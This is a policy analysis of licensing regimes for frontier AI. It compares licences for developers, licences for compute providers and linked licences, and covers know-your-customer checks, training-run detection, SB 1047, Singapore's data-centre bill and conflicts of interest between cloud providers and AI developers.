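The bill's penalties address a weakness of fines, which do little to deter a company with few assets. Decision-makers who recklessly broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and the company could lose its authorisation and forfeit assets. The bill also provides for a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forced dissolution. Even the managers of a thinly funded subsidiary could face these penalties, provided the authority found out what they were doing.

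### Export controls on finished models

The Commerce Department's June 2026 export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 may be the closest the United States has come to licensing an AI developer. The controls worked much like a suspended deployment licence while Anthropic kept both models switched off worldwide.

The resemblance depends heavily on Anthropic's inability to separate foreign users from American ones, since a developer that could do so would have continued to serve Americans. Export controls of this kind would also do little about a model that a developer trains in the United States and lets only its American staff use. Nor did they let the department examine a risk plan before training or order tests halfway through. They showed that the government can use an existing law to take a frontier model off the market quickly, but they are a poor substitute for a licence as a way to supervise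 how developers make models.

### Objections to licensing developers

In *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reject licensing altogether. Their first objection is that it would be hard to enforce. A malicious developer can ignore the requirement and train its model anyway. A government could make data centres report heavy users, but as training gets cheaper it would have to watch more and more people. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that the developers of Falcon, then one of the most capable open-source language models, could have trained it for less than $1 million, with 384 chips running for two months.

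Falcon is a poor example for judging a licence that covers only frontier models. At 40% of peak speed, the chips that trained it would have performed about 2.5 × 10²³ operations, about 1/400 of a threshold of 10²⁶. It shows that a good model was already cheap to train, while the most capable models remained expensive. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that a licence for only the most powerful models may be more feasible, but they argue that the cost of any given level of capability will keep falling, so licensing would gain a few years at most.

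The value of a few extra years depends on how people use them. If dangerous capabilities appear first in the largest models, a licence gives the authority and the public time to prepare before cheap copies arrive. Anderljung and colleagues argue that a model may become less risky as society's defences improve, and that safe frontier models could help build those defences. The objection still holds if nobody uses the time to strengthen those defences.

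Narayanan and Kapoor also think that licensing could increase the risks from AI by leaving only a handful of companies able to build the best models. When thousands of applications depend on one model, a single flaw exposes all of them. For example, every employer using that model could reject the same job applicant. A few developers would also gain great influence over which opinions people encounter. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather have a varied group of academics, companies and charities build and examine advanced models. They cite computer security, where openness about flaws has worked better than secrecy.

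Anderljung and colleagues draw a different lesson from computer security. Researchers who find a flaw in a program often keep it quiet until the company has had time to repair it, and a developer might similarly withhold a model's weights until it can release them safely. The comparison is limited because a software company can usually issue a repair within months, while nobody knows how long it would take to make a dangerous model safe to release, or whether it is possible.

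The worry about competition is harder to answer. If compliance cost every licensed developer $20 million a year, that would be 0.2% of spending for a company with a $10 billion budget, but would add about 14% to the costs of the start-up with a single $144 million training run. Anderljung and colleagues accept that regulation can strengthen established companies, and suggest subsidies for smaller ones. A high threshold also helps, since most small developers would never need a licence, but a company that wants to challenge OpenAI would have to cross it at some point.

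Narayanan and Kapoor see the lobbying for licences as regulatory capture, in which an industry bends regulation to its own advantage. OpenAI was among those proposing a licence for the most powerful models, and several of its employees helped write *Frontier AI Regulation*. The industry's involvement is a good reason to examine the details of a proposal, such as who sets the tests and how much they cost a newcomer, but it does not show that the risk from these models is imaginary.

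Capture could also happen after the law passes. The authority would have to learn about frontier models mostly from the companies it licenses, and would compete with them for staff. An official who hopes to work for a developer may be reluctant to refuse its application. Anderljung and colleagues propose making former regulators wait before taking jobs in the industry, rotating staff, and involving independent experts and a wide range of groups in rule-making. The Hawley-Blumenthal framework included strict conflict-of-interest rules for the same reason. These measures make favouritism harder, but to have its own source of knowledge, the authority would also have to pay for expert staff and be able to test models itself.

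### The developer that never applies

The objection that a developer can ignore the law is strongest when only the developer needs a licence. Suppose the start-up rents its 30,000 chips and never applies for one. It submits no risk plan, so no official asks about its security. Nobody inspects its checkpoints, because the authority does not know they exist. The authority cannot issue a suspension order either, because it does not know who the developer is or where to find it.

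Requiring a licence to deploy a model offers some protection, because a company that launches a powerful chatbot does so publicly. Unlicensed sellers of medicines also struggle to stay hidden, since they need to attract customers. But a developer can profit from a model without launching it, for instance by using it to write software or trade shares, or by selling it privately to a few buyers.

Anderljung and colleagues list several ways for regulators to learn about AI development, including voluntary disclosure, compulsory reports, audits and protection for whistleblowers. Disclosure and reports depend on the developer coming forward, and an auditor has to know which company to visit. A whistleblower could expose the start-up, but it may have only a few dozen employees, all of whom might own shares in it. Outside the company, the suppliers of its chips and electricity are the most likely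 to know about the run, and a law that licenses only the developer does not require them to tell anyone.

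## Licensing the compute provider

Under a provider licence, a company would need approval to run or rent out machines above a certain scale. If a start-up rents 30,000 chips without applying for a developer licence, the provider still knows that its customer has enough computing power to train a frontier model, because it signed the contract, connected the machines and sends the bills.

Heim and colleagues only briefly raise the idea of licensing compute providers, comparing it to the licensing of water suppliers and other operators of critical infrastructure. But most of their paper is about duties that could become conditions of a licence. They think a compute provider can secure systems, keep records, verify customers' claims and enforce rules.

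### What the licence would require

A cloud company like Microsoft already does much of the security work. It guards the building, updates the software built into the hardware, keeps customers' work separate and runs firewalls. The customer manages its own passwords, staff and access rules. Heim and colleagues judge that good practice on both sides stops most opportunistic attackers, but almost certainly not state-backed hackers. A licence could set a higher standard for any site able to train a frontier model, much as American rules already do for data centres that hold medical records or technical data on weapons. Security is the provider role that needs the least knowledge of the customer's work, but securing the site does not stop a thief from using a password stolen from one of the developer's employees.

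Providers already keep records for sending bills, catching fraud and repairing faults. The licence would specify which records to keep and for how long. The provider could hold detailed logs until an official had legal grounds to demand them, but might have to report a very large training run immediately. If a model later caused harm, the logs would help identify who had trained it, which matters most when the developer has kept no honest records of its own.

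The provider can check a claim against how its machines are being used. If the start-up says it is training ten small models rather than one large one, the provider can see whether the machines are working as ten separate groups or as a single cluster. Heim and colleagues suggest spot checks for less risky work and continuous monitoring for the riskiest.

The provider can enforce rules by closing an account, reducing the number of chips available to the customer or slowing the work while officials investigate. Providers regularly cut off customers who break their terms of service, so this needs no new technology. Blocking one dangerous model while the customer's other work continues is much harder, because the provider cannot normally tell which model is running.

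Verification results don't always show whether a customer should be stopped. The police might have intelligence that justifies stopping a customer whose records look perfect, while a failed check may only reflect a mistake on a form. A licence should therefore specify when the provider must act at once and when it should report and wait.

### Checking a customer, step by step

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, work out the customer check in more detail, using the rules that banks follow against money laundering as a model. They propose it as a duty on American providers, backed by penalties, but the same steps could be conditions of a licence:

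1. The government sets a compute threshold and reviews it regularly. Egan and Heim suggested starting at about the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, which were leading models in 2023. Providers already bill by the chip-hour, so they can convert a customer's hours into operations.
2. Before a customer crosses the threshold, the provider collects its name, proof of incorporation, registered address, tax number and list of directors. It also identifies the people who ultimately own or control the company, and checks the answers against official registers.
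3. The customer explains in general terms what it wants the computing power for, and whether it will sublet any of it.
4. The provider compares the customer with the government's description of a high-risk case and reports a match. Warning signs include a place on a sanctions list, money of unclear origin, close ties to a country of concern and a request for far more computing power than the leading models need.
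5. While the contract runs, the provider watches for changes, such as a sudden increase in chips or signs of training by a customer that said it would only run finished models.
6. The provider keeps records of whom it supplied and whom it refused.

The ownership check is probably the easiest to evade. Egan and Heim hoped that a new federal rule requiring companies to disclose their owners to the Treasury would expose shell companies. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted companies formed in the United States, so a provider that suspects an American shell company would have to do more of the investigation itself.

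Timing is another difficulty. For customers whose needs are unclear at the start, Egan and Heim suggest alerts at points such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. With a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and chips running at 40% of peak speed, the start-up would set off those alerts after about 49 and 78 days and cross the threshold after about 98. An authority that wants to approve training in advance would not learn of the run until it was half finished.

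They expect this to be rare. A customer usually has to reserve thousands of chips well ahead, and a contract worth tens of millions of dollars goes through a sales team. Most customers also use far less or far more than the threshold. A licence could therefore require the check before the provider hands over any cluster that could reach the threshold during the contract. The alerts would then be a backup for contracts that grow.

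Someone also has to check that providers comply. American banks had to report large cash transactions from the early 1970s, but regulators did not enforce the rule for more than a decade, and few banks complied. In 1985 a $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston led to a sharp rise in reports and to more evasion by customers. Egan and Heim conclude that a compute authority should be willing to impose substantial penalties early, and suggest rewarding employees who report violations. If providers needed a licence, the authority could also make inspections a condition of operating.

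### What the provider can see

Between October 2023 and February 2024, Heim and colleagues conducted six interviews with large and small commercial providers. They also studied published privacy policies. The table draws mainly on their findings.

| Information | Does the provider normally have it? | Can the customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, payment details and internet addresses | Yes | Often, for example with false documents or a shell company |
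| Number and type of chips, and hours of use | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
| Location of the machines | Yes | No |
| Power use and traffic between machines | Usually | Yes, but the work becomes less efficient |
| How hard each chip is working | Some providers collect it | Yes, but the work becomes less efficient |
| Code and training data | No, unless the customer agrees or the law compels access | It has no need to |
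| The model's behaviour and the quality of its safety tests | No | It has no need to |

Chip-hours are the most reliable item here, but estimates of total operations based on them can be far off. Suppose the provider knows only that the start-up had 30,000 H100s for 100 days. In 16-bit arithmetic, those chips could perform about 2.6 × 10²⁶ operations at full speed, or about 10²⁶ at 40% of peak. In 8-bit arithmetic, the maximum would be about 5.1 × 10²⁶. Counters on the chips can narrow the range if the provider has access to them.

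Even with an exact count, a provider could not tell how many operations went into one model. Developers also use computing power to test designs and repeat failed attempts, and Egan and Heim estimate that total use could be two to four times what the final training run needs. A customer that used 2 × 10²⁶ operations may therefore have trained its final model with only 5 × 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. The provider can say with some confidence that a customer did not exceed a threshold, but an authority will often need the developer's own records to show that it did.

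The provider can see even less of safety testing. If the start-up claims to have spent three days testing whether its model would help someone make a biological weapon, the provider may be able to confirm that the machines were running a model, but it cannot see what the testers asked, whether the answers were alarming or whether anyone changed the model afterwards.

### Recognising a training run

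In a large training run, tens of thousands of chips work at a fairly constant rate and exchange data with one another in regular ways, with little traffic to or from the internet. The machines that run a chatbot, by contrast, exchange messages with users all day. A provider could write rules to detect the training pattern, or train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples how to sort workloads.

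Workload classifiers have performed well on research data. Heim and colleagues cite the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which has technical measurements from more than 3,000 workloads on AI chips. Classifiers trained on it distinguished workloads from ten kinds of AI model with 95% accuracy. Other researchers have reached similar accuracy on scientific computing, in some cases using only data on power use.

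But the data came mostly from workloads the researchers ran themselves, probably with more uniform software than real customers use, and covered only a few arrangements of hardware. A 5% error rate can also make most alerts false when disguised training runs are rare. Suppose a provider hosts 2,000 workloads, of which 20 are frontier training runs that customers have described as something else. A classifier that is right 95% of the time for both kinds of workload would catch 19 of the 20, but it would also flag 99 innocent workloads, so about five in six alerts would be false.

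The provider can reduce false alerts by counting chips before looking for patterns. If only 40 customers have enough hardware for a frontier run, the same error rate would produce about two false alerts, and the provider could ask those customers for an explanation. Heim and colleagues propose a similar process. The provider lists the hardware configurations that could train a frontier model, gets a declaration from anyone who rents one, and uses the classifier to check the declaration. A person follows up on the doubtful cases.

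A customer can also try to fool the classifier, for instance by using unusual number formats or leaving the chips partly idle. These methods waste computing power, which Heim and colleagues suggest might make many of them too expensive.

The expense of disguising a training run is unlikely to deter a developer that stands to gain a great deal. If a disguise made the start-up's $144 million run 20% more expensive, it would add about $29 million, which a developer expecting to gain $200 million from an unlicensed run could easily pay.

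The usage pattern that identifies training will also change. In early 2024, Heim and colleagues were confident that the long first stage of training could be recognised. Developers have since put much more computing power into reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and learns from the results. Much of that work is running the model, so it may look more like ordinary use. Providers would need developers' help to keep their classifiers up to date, and some developers would prefer the classifiers to fail.

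Researchers are also studying ways for a customer to prove a fact without revealing its secrets. Some newer chips, including the H100, have a trusted execution environment, a sealed area that hides code and data even from the machine's owner. The chip can also produce a signed statement about what ran inside. A developer could in principle use these features to prove to an authority that it ran a particular safety test and got a particular result, while keeping the model's weights hidden.

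In early 2024 nobody had fully validated these methods in commercial use. One proposed way to verify training data still required the developer to share sensitive information with the verifier. The same technology can also make a provider's job harder. Egan and Heim note that some cloud companies sell it as a guarantee that they cannot look at a customer's data. A signed statement that a test took place also does not show that the test was good.

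### Two attempts in American law

In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have required cloud companies to verify the identity of foreign customers and report those who trained very large AI models. President Trump had ordered the identity checks in January 2021 as a measure against hacking, and President Biden's 2023 order on AI added the reporting duty.

American cloud companies and their foreign resellers would have had to run a customer identification programme covering every foreign customer, however small. A presidential advisory committee on telecommunications had criticised that breadth in 2023. According to Heim and colleagues, critics thought the rule would do little against hackers while harming privacy and American companies' sales. The rule did not cover American customers, so it would not have revealed a domestic start-up. The government could have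 made a provider restrict an account only in response to malicious cyber activity by foreigners, not because a customer was training a risky model.

The department does not appear to have issued a final rule. Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, which removed the basis for the reports on training, but Trump's own 2021 order did not depend on Biden's. The export rule of November 2026 now restricts some foreign customers' access to chips but does not create a general identity check for American customers.

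California's SB 1047 would have covered domestic customers too. Besides its duties on developers, the bill applied to anyone operating a computing cluster with a peak of at least 10²⁰ operations per second and fast internal connections. When a customer used enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill, the operator had to:

- collect the customer's identity and business purpose
- assess whether the customer intended to train such a model
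- log the internet addresses and times of access
- keep records for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request
- be able to shut down the customer's resources promptly.

This was close to Egan and Heim's scheme, with an off switch added. It was not a licence, because an operator did not need approval to open a cluster. The operator also did not have to refuse a developer that had no safety plan.

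The cluster duties would have applied only to clusters with a peak of at least 10²⁰ operations per second, which takes about 100,000 H100s in 16-bit arithmetic, or half as many in 8-bit. If a small provider had only the 30,000 chips that it rented to the start-up, its cluster would have fallen below that threshold, even though the start-up could pass 10²⁶ operations in 98 days. Biden's order used the same threshold to decide which clusters had to be reported, and Heim and colleagues point out that it would miss some that are capable of frontier training. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, and the frontier AI law that California adopted a year later left out the cluster duties.

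### Singapore's licence

Singapore has gone further than either American proposal in one respect, because it will require large providers to hold a licence. The digital ministry (MDDI)'s announcement, *New Digital Infrastructure Bill To Strengthen The Foundations For Singapore's Digital Economy* (2026), describes the bill, which the government introduced on 8 September. Parliament passed it on 7 October, according to The Straits Times' *Major data centres to meet stricter security, resilience rules*. The government expected the Act to take effect in 2027, according to Lianhe Zaobao's *大型数码基础设施拟纳入执照监管 提高安全韧性*, and companies will then have six months to apply.

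The main licence covers data centres that serve outside customers and have at least 10 megawatts of capacity for computers and network equipment. It also covers cloud companies that have earned an average of at least S$100 million (about US$78 million) a year from users in Singapore over the previous three years, counting only computing infrastructure and platforms for building software. Licence holders must protect their sites and systems, plan for disasters, and report cyberattacks and interruptions. A separate licence for data centres of at least 3 megawatts deals mainly with energy efficiency.

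The regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority, will be able to suspend or revoke a licence. For most breaches it can fine a company up to S$1 million or 10% of its annual turnover in Singapore, whichever is higher, according to CNA's *MPs back tighter data centre regulations but raise questions on competitiveness, sustainability*. For a company with a turnover of S$500 million there, the maximum fine would be S$50 million.

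A 10-megawatt site is large enough to matter for AI. It could power about 7,700 H100s, since each draws roughly 1.3 kilowatts including its share of the server. At 40% of peak speed, they would perform 10²⁵ operations in 38 days and 10²⁶ in a little over a year. But the licence is meant to keep banking and other services running, and none of the duties the ministry describes concerns what customers train. A provider could meet all of them while renting the whole site to a developer that had never tested a model.

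The bill's limits also reflect its focus on outages. They are reasonable for that purpose but would be serious loopholes in a law about AI. The main licence leaves out data centres that a company uses only for itself, which is where some developers train. MDDI's *Public Consultation on the Digital Infrastructure Bill* (2026) says that when customers install their own servers in an operator's building, the operator's duties will not extend to equipment it does not control. A foreign developer's payments would not count towards the S$100 million, which includes only revenue from users in Singapore.

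Singapore will still gain three things an AI authority would need: knowledge of who runs its large commercial data centres, notice when ownership changes reach 5%, and officials with powers to investigate. A later law could add customer checks to the licence without starting from scratch.

### Secrets, hospitals and safety expertise

Customers have good reasons to dislike a provider that monitors them. A competitor could learn from chip-hours alone when a developer had begun a large training run. Foreign customers may worry more about the American government. In 2022 it used its intelligence powers to demand access to at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts, according to a Microsoft figure cited by Heim and colleagues.

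They reply that a well-designed scheme would apply only to the few companies renting enough chips for frontier AI, and would use information that providers mostly hold already. European privacy law protects people much more strictly than companies. Providers could also keep their records to themselves unless they had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. These limits address most of the concern about ordinary users, as long as the threshold stays high. They give less protection to a developer that rents from a competitor, so a licence should also require the provider to separate the staff who do the checks from its own AI teams.

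Suspending a licence could do more harm than the breach. In October 2023 the cooling system failed at one data centre in Singapore, and for more than 12 hours customers of major banks had trouble paying or getting cash. MDDI counted about 2.5 million failed payments and cash-machine transactions. If an authority closed all of Microsoft's data centres to punish it for supplying one unlicensed developer, hospitals and banks would suffer too, and few could move to another cloud company quickly. Microsoft would know this and might not take the threat seriously.

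The authority therefore needs sanctions it could actually use. It could order the provider to cut off one customer, bar it from new contracts for frontier training, or put an inspector on site at the provider's expense. The law could also separate permission to host large training runs from permission to run a cloud business, so that the authority could withdraw the first without taking hospital records offline. Water companies can't simply be shut down either, so English law allows a court to appoint a special administrator to run one that has seriously failed in its duties while the water supply continues.

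Even a ban on training would have to be narrow, because the same chips can train a model one week and run it for the public the next, and a hospital may depend on that model. Ordering a halt to a particular training run is safer than ordering a cluster switched off.

The lack of safety expertise is harder to fix. A cloud company employs people who understand networks, cooling and fraud, but it has no particular reason to employ someone who can judge whether a model would help make a pathogen. Suppose a start-up gives its real name, truthfully says it wants to train a large language model, and pays on time. The provider guards the site, keeps every record and reports the run. Both companies have then obeyed a law that licenses only the provider, even though nobody has asked the start-up for a risk plan or tested its model.

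Heim and colleagues suggest that the provider could instead ask the developer, before supplying the chips, for proof that it has notified the government or obtained its approval. The provider can do this without knowing anything about pathogens, but only if the law also requires the developer to have such proof.

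## Making the provider check the developer's licence

Under linked licences, a provider may supply enough computing power for a frontier training run only to a licensed developer. This deals with the main weakness of licensing either company alone. A start-up that wants to rent 30,000 chips has to apply for a licence, because a law-abiding provider will not rent to it without one.

No country appears to have a law that makes computing providers check an AI developer's licence. Heim and colleagues describe many parts of such a law, including a power to pause a run that uses more computing power than its approval allows.

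### From the request to the shutdown

With a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP, the procedure for the start-up could work like this:

1. The start-up asks a provider for 30,000 H100s for 100 days. It gives its licence number and the documents for the know-your-customer check.
2. The provider works out the largest training run that the contract would allow, including any option to extend it. If that is below the threshold, the start-up needs no licence.
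3. If it is above the threshold, the provider looks up the number in an official register. It confirms that the licence belongs to this company, is in force and covers a run of this size.
4. If everything matches, the provider supplies the chips. Otherwise it refuses and tells the authority, so that the start-up cannot quietly try the next provider.
5. During the contract, the provider counts the operations and pauses the work if the total passes the licensed amount.
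6. If the authority suspends the licence, it notifies the provider, which saves a checkpoint and stops the run within a fixed time, such as 24 hours.
7. The provider keeps a record of the estimate, the answer from the register and the chips it supplied.

The provider could submit the licence number and the size of the contract to the register and get back only a yes or a no, so the register would not have to reveal the rest of the developer's plans. That would matter to a developer renting from Google, which competes with it and would like to know how large its next model will be.

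Saving a checkpoint matters because the authority may have made a mistake. If it simply had the machines switched off, the start-up could lose weeks of training. Even with a checkpoint, 30,000 idle chips at $2 per chip-hour cost $1.44 million a day, so a two-week suspension would cost about $20 million. Heim and colleagues would include an appeals process, which would have to take days, not months, for runs of this size.

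They also say that before providers can enforce anything, a government has to settle when a developer may have computing power at a particular scale, how regulators and providers communicate, and which decisions each of them makes. The division of decisions is easy to neglect, but if an official calls Microsoft with a vague concern about a customer, Microsoft needs to know whether it is being ordered to act.

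### When the licence is forged, expired or exceeded

A fault-based rule, under which a provider that made the required check owes nothing if its customer deceived it, settles most cases.

If the licence is a forgery, the developer has committed an offence. The provider is liable only if it relied on the document the developer sent without checking the register, a mistake that sellers of radioactive material have made with forged paper licences. A developer could also use the number of a genuine licence that belongs to someone else. The licence would appear valid in the register, so the provider must also check that the customer is the licence holder. The authority could also notify the holder of each new contract, which would soon alert a company to a $60 million order it had not placed.

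An expired licence is simpler, because the provider can see the expiry date. The provider should be liable if it starts a contract after that date or lets one run past it. The law needs an exception for a developer that applied to renew on time and is waiting for a decision. American administrative law already has this exception for many federal licences, which stay in force until the agency decides on the renewal.

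Liability is harder to assign when a run exceeds its licence. The developer should bear most of it, because only the developer knows how much computation it has used across all sites and how much of that went into a given model. The provider should be responsible for the computation done on its own machines, but the law has to specify how the provider measures it.

Suppose the start-up has a licence for 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP and an option to extend its contract. At 40% of peak speed, its 30,000 chips would reach the limit after about 146 days. If the provider had to assume that every chip was always working at full speed, it would have to stop the run after about 59 days, when the chips had actually performed only 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider could avoid this by reading the chips' performance counters. The law could let it use those readings if the customer agrees to share them, and require it to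 assume full speed if the customer refuses. Most developers would then choose to share them.

### Three proposals to license both companies

In May 2023, the week after OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, asked Congress for a licensing regime, Microsoft endorsed the idea and proposed licensing data centres too. In *Governing AI*, the company's president, Brad Smith (2023), proposed requiring developers of "highly capable" models to give advance notice of large training runs, assess the risks and let outside experts test the model before release. Data-centre operators would have to meet standards for physical security, cybersecurity and safety, and perhaps help to enforce export controls.

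His plan connects the two licences mainly by requiring the developer to "know the cloud", meaning to use a licensed data centre. The operator's customer checks would only "help regulators get comfortable" that the developer had its licences. He raises the possibility that operators would report large uses of computing power for officials to investigate, but he does not say that an operator must turn away a developer without a licence. Since investigating takes time, the start-up's run could be well under way before anyone ordered it to stop.

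The operator would have more power over AI that controls critical infrastructure, such as an electricity grid. Those systems could run only in licensed data centres, and the operator would need to be able to intervene if the software's own safety controls failed.

Microsoft had a commercial interest in the plan because it sells space in the kind of data centre that would qualify. However, Brad Smith said that developers should have several vendors to choose from and could also build their own sites. GeekWire's *How can humanity reap AI’s rewards and minimize its risks?*, a report on Smith's call for licensing, points out that licensing could protect established companies from competition. The paperwork would be much harder for a start-up with 40 staff than for Microsoft, which the article says already had nearly 350 employees working on AI governance.

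Gregory Smith's 2024 scheme for Microsoft and OpenAI also relies on the developer to use an approved data centre. He does not discuss what Microsoft should do if OpenAI has no approval to train. Separate licences are only one of his options. A single licence for the developer would mean fewer applications, but the authority would have no direct power over the data centre.

*A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, by ControlAI, a non-profit that warns of human extinction from superintelligent AI, comes closer to linked licences. It proposes a training licence for models above 10²⁵ FLOP and a compute licence for cloud companies and data centres that operate above 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. Providers would have to track their hardware and check their customers. The stated aim is to keep large-scale computing power away from unregulated AI development. A duty to refuse unlicensed developers would fit that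 aim, but ControlAI does not explicitly propose one. A third licence would cover people who build applications on an approved model, and would be granted automatically if they do not make the model significantly more capable.

The two numbers do not match. The second, 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, is the peak speed of about 100 H100s. At 40% of peak, those chips would take this long to reach the training threshold:

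10²⁵ ÷ (10¹⁷ × 0.40) = 2.5 × 10⁸ seconds, or about eight years

A university could rent 100 H100s for about $1.8 million a year at $2 per chip-hour. If it bought them for its own data centre, it would need a compute licence, even though 100 chips are too few to train a frontier model in any useful time. Finishing a run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 100 days takes about 2,900 H100s, which have a combined peak of 2.9 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. California's SB 1047 had the opposite problem, because its cluster threshold was too high to cover the start-up's provider.

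ControlAI could defend a low threshold as a precaution against developers that divide a training run among many small providers, but the law could then require little of the smallest sites, perhaps only registration. The law also needs a second threshold to determine which customers a provider must check. A cloud company with a million chips should not have to look up a licence for a customer who rents eight.

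ControlAI's campaign has since concentrated on banning superintelligence. Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) records a House of Lords speech in January that still listed licensing among the group's proposals and put the group's supporters in Parliament at more than 100. ControlAI's *UK ASI Draft Bill* would prohibit the development of superintelligence in Britain and restrict its precursors. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, a type that very rarely becomes law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*.

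### Peak speed or likely use

Before the contract starts, the provider has no readings from the chips, so it can only estimate the largest run. It can assume that the chips will work at full speed throughout, or at a more realistic share of it. For a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP and a contract of 100 days, the choice changes the number of H100s that triggers the check:

10²⁶ ÷ (989 × 10¹² × 8,640,000) ≈ 11,700 chips at full speed

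11,700 ÷ 0.40 ≈ 29,000 chips at 40% of peak

| H100s rented for 100 days | Total at full speed (FLOP) | Total at 40% of peak (FLOP) | Who has to show a licence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 0.9 × 10²⁶ | 0.3 × 10²⁶ | Nobody under either rule |
| 20,000 | 1.7 × 10²⁶ | 0.7 × 10²⁶ | The customer, but only under the full-speed rule |
| 30,000 | 2.6 × 10²⁶ | 1.0 × 10²⁶ | The customer under both rules |

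The full-speed rule is safe but catches too many customers. Nobody keeps 20,000 chips at full speed for 100 days, and a bank that rents them to run a finished model has no reason to hold a training licence. The 40% rule would exempt the bank, but it could also miss a developer with very efficient software. With 28,000 chips running at 50% of peak for 100 days, that developer would perform 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations without having had to show a licence.

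A law could use both figures. A customer with more than 29,000 chips would need a licence unless it could prove that it was not training a large model. A customer with between 11,700 and 29,000 could instead sign a declaration that no training run would exceed 10²⁶ FLOP and let the provider read the counters. A false declaration would be an offence, and the readings would give the provider time to act before the customer exceeded the limit.

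Whatever the rule, the authority should publish the speed that providers must assume for each type of chip, because otherwise two honest providers could reach opposite conclusions about the same contract. Heim and colleagues calculate that 10²⁶ operations would take about 60,000 H100s running for 90 days at 34% of peak. With a peak of 989 trillion operations per second, about 38,000 would be enough, so they must have assumed a slower chip. The type of arithmetic also matters. At full speed for 100 days, the same number of operations would take 11,700 chips, but only about 5,900 if the customer trains in 8-bit arithmetic.

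The length of the contract matters as much as the number of chips. A customer who rents 10,000 H100s for 100 days stays below both thresholds, but would pass 10²⁶ operations in about ten months if the chips ran at 40% of peak speed. The provider therefore has to repeat the estimate whenever a customer renews, and include the time already used.

### When the developer owns the machines

This check works only if a separate company supplies the developer's computing power and can refuse to do so. Several of the largest developers own much of their computing power, and others rent it from companies that partly own them. The table shows these arrangements at the end of 2025, according to company announcements and press reports.

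| Developer | Where its computing power came from | Was there an independent provider? |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Its own data centres, largely with chips it designed | No |
| Meta | Mostly its own data centres, plus rented cloud capacity and a planned site in Louisiana to be leased from a joint venture that it part-owned | Only for the rented capacity |
| xAI | Its own data centres around Memphis, with plans to lease some chips from a financing company | Hardly |
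| OpenAI | Rented from Microsoft, Oracle and others | Yes, but Microsoft owned about 27% of OpenAI |
| Anthropic | Rented mainly from Amazon and Google, with plans for dedicated data centres | Yes, but both had invested in Anthropic |

Amazon had put $8 billion into Anthropic by then, and court documents reported in March 2025 showed that Google owned about 14% of the company. If investors set up a company only to buy chips and lease them to one developer, the chips have a separate owner on paper, but that owner has no other customers and probably nobody on its staff who would refuse the developer.

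A provider that owns shares in a developer gains more by ignoring a missing licence. Suppose a developer would make $200 million from an unlicensed run, and a provider would earn $30 million from renting out the machines. If the provider also owns 27% of the developer, its share of the developer's gain adds $54 million, bringing its total to $84 million. With a 10% chance of detection, the fine needed to deter the provider rises from $300 million to $840 million, even if the developer offers it no extra money.

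Heim and colleagues say that such partners have unusually strong incentives to collude on false reports, because both profit from rapid progress. They also note that the US Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into these partnerships in January 2024, though the inquiry concerned competition rather than safety.

The conflict can also harm other developers. A cloud company with a stake in Anthropic might be slow to check a rival's licence, or find fault with its documents. Linked licences limit this better than a general duty to avoid risky customers, because the register shows definitively whether a developer is licensed. The law could also require providers to give written reasons for refusing a licensed developer.

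### Remedies for in-house computing power

One remedy is to treat internal use like a sale. Egan and Heim raise the possibility that large technology companies would monitor and record their own computing use under the same rules that apply to customers' use. Google's data-centre division, for example, would have to look up the licence of Google's AI researchers, estimate the size of their largest run and keep the records.

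When the provider and the developer are the same company, a licence check on its own doesn't give anyone independent the power to refuse, because the manager who checks the licence and the researcher who wants the chips have the same chief executive. The check still has some value. A named manager has to sign a statement that the training run is within the licence, and may hesitate to commit an offence for an employer that could later blame them.

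The law could strengthen that manager's position by separating the compliance unit from the rest of the company. The unit could report to independent directors and control the software that assigns work to chips, and the company could need the authority's consent to dismiss the unit's head. The manager would still face pressure from colleagues whose shares depend for their value on the next model. A government could go further and require the company to put its machines in a separate business, but the parent would still profit from an unlicensed run if it owned that business.

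Heim and colleagues also suggest limiting the partnerships that create the strongest incentives to collude, possibly through antitrust law. This would make providers more independent, but it would also restrict developers' funding. OpenAI and Anthropic raised billions of dollars from cloud companies, and without that money they would have found it harder to compete with Google. A milder rule would let a cloud company invest in a developer but require an outside auditor to check that developer's licence.

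Outside inspection does not require anyone in the company to be independent. Heim and colleagues recommend spot checks and mention a chip registry, in which sellers report who receives advanced chips. With a registry, inspectors would know roughly how many chips a site should contain. They can also read the electricity meter. If a developer claimed that a hall with 30,000 H100s was idle, a steady load near 39 megawatts would show that the claim was false.

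At Google, though, inspectors would find tens of thousands of busy chips on any day, most of them doing lawful work such as answering users' questions. They would need the scheduling logs, which record which team used which chips and for what. An independent provider normally can't see its customer's code, so the authority has to combine records from two companies. In-house computing power is easier to supervise in this respect, because Google has the code, the test results and the machine logs, and the authority could demand them all under one licence. But Google could also falsify them all, which is why Heim and colleagues suggest a whistleblower scheme for these cases.

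The remaining remedy is to put the data-centre conditions into the developer's own licence. The developer would need approval for the site as well as the run, and would have to admit inspectors and keep tamper-resistant logs. Brad Smith would similarly let a developer operate its own cloud if it met the same standards as a commercial operator.

The authority could also require the check when chips are sold, so that Nvidia could sell large numbers only to licensed data centres. Heim and colleagues suggest linking access to advanced chips to compliance in this way, though Nvidia could not cut off a buyer that later broke the rules. Google designs many of its own chips, so the factory that makes them would have to do the check.

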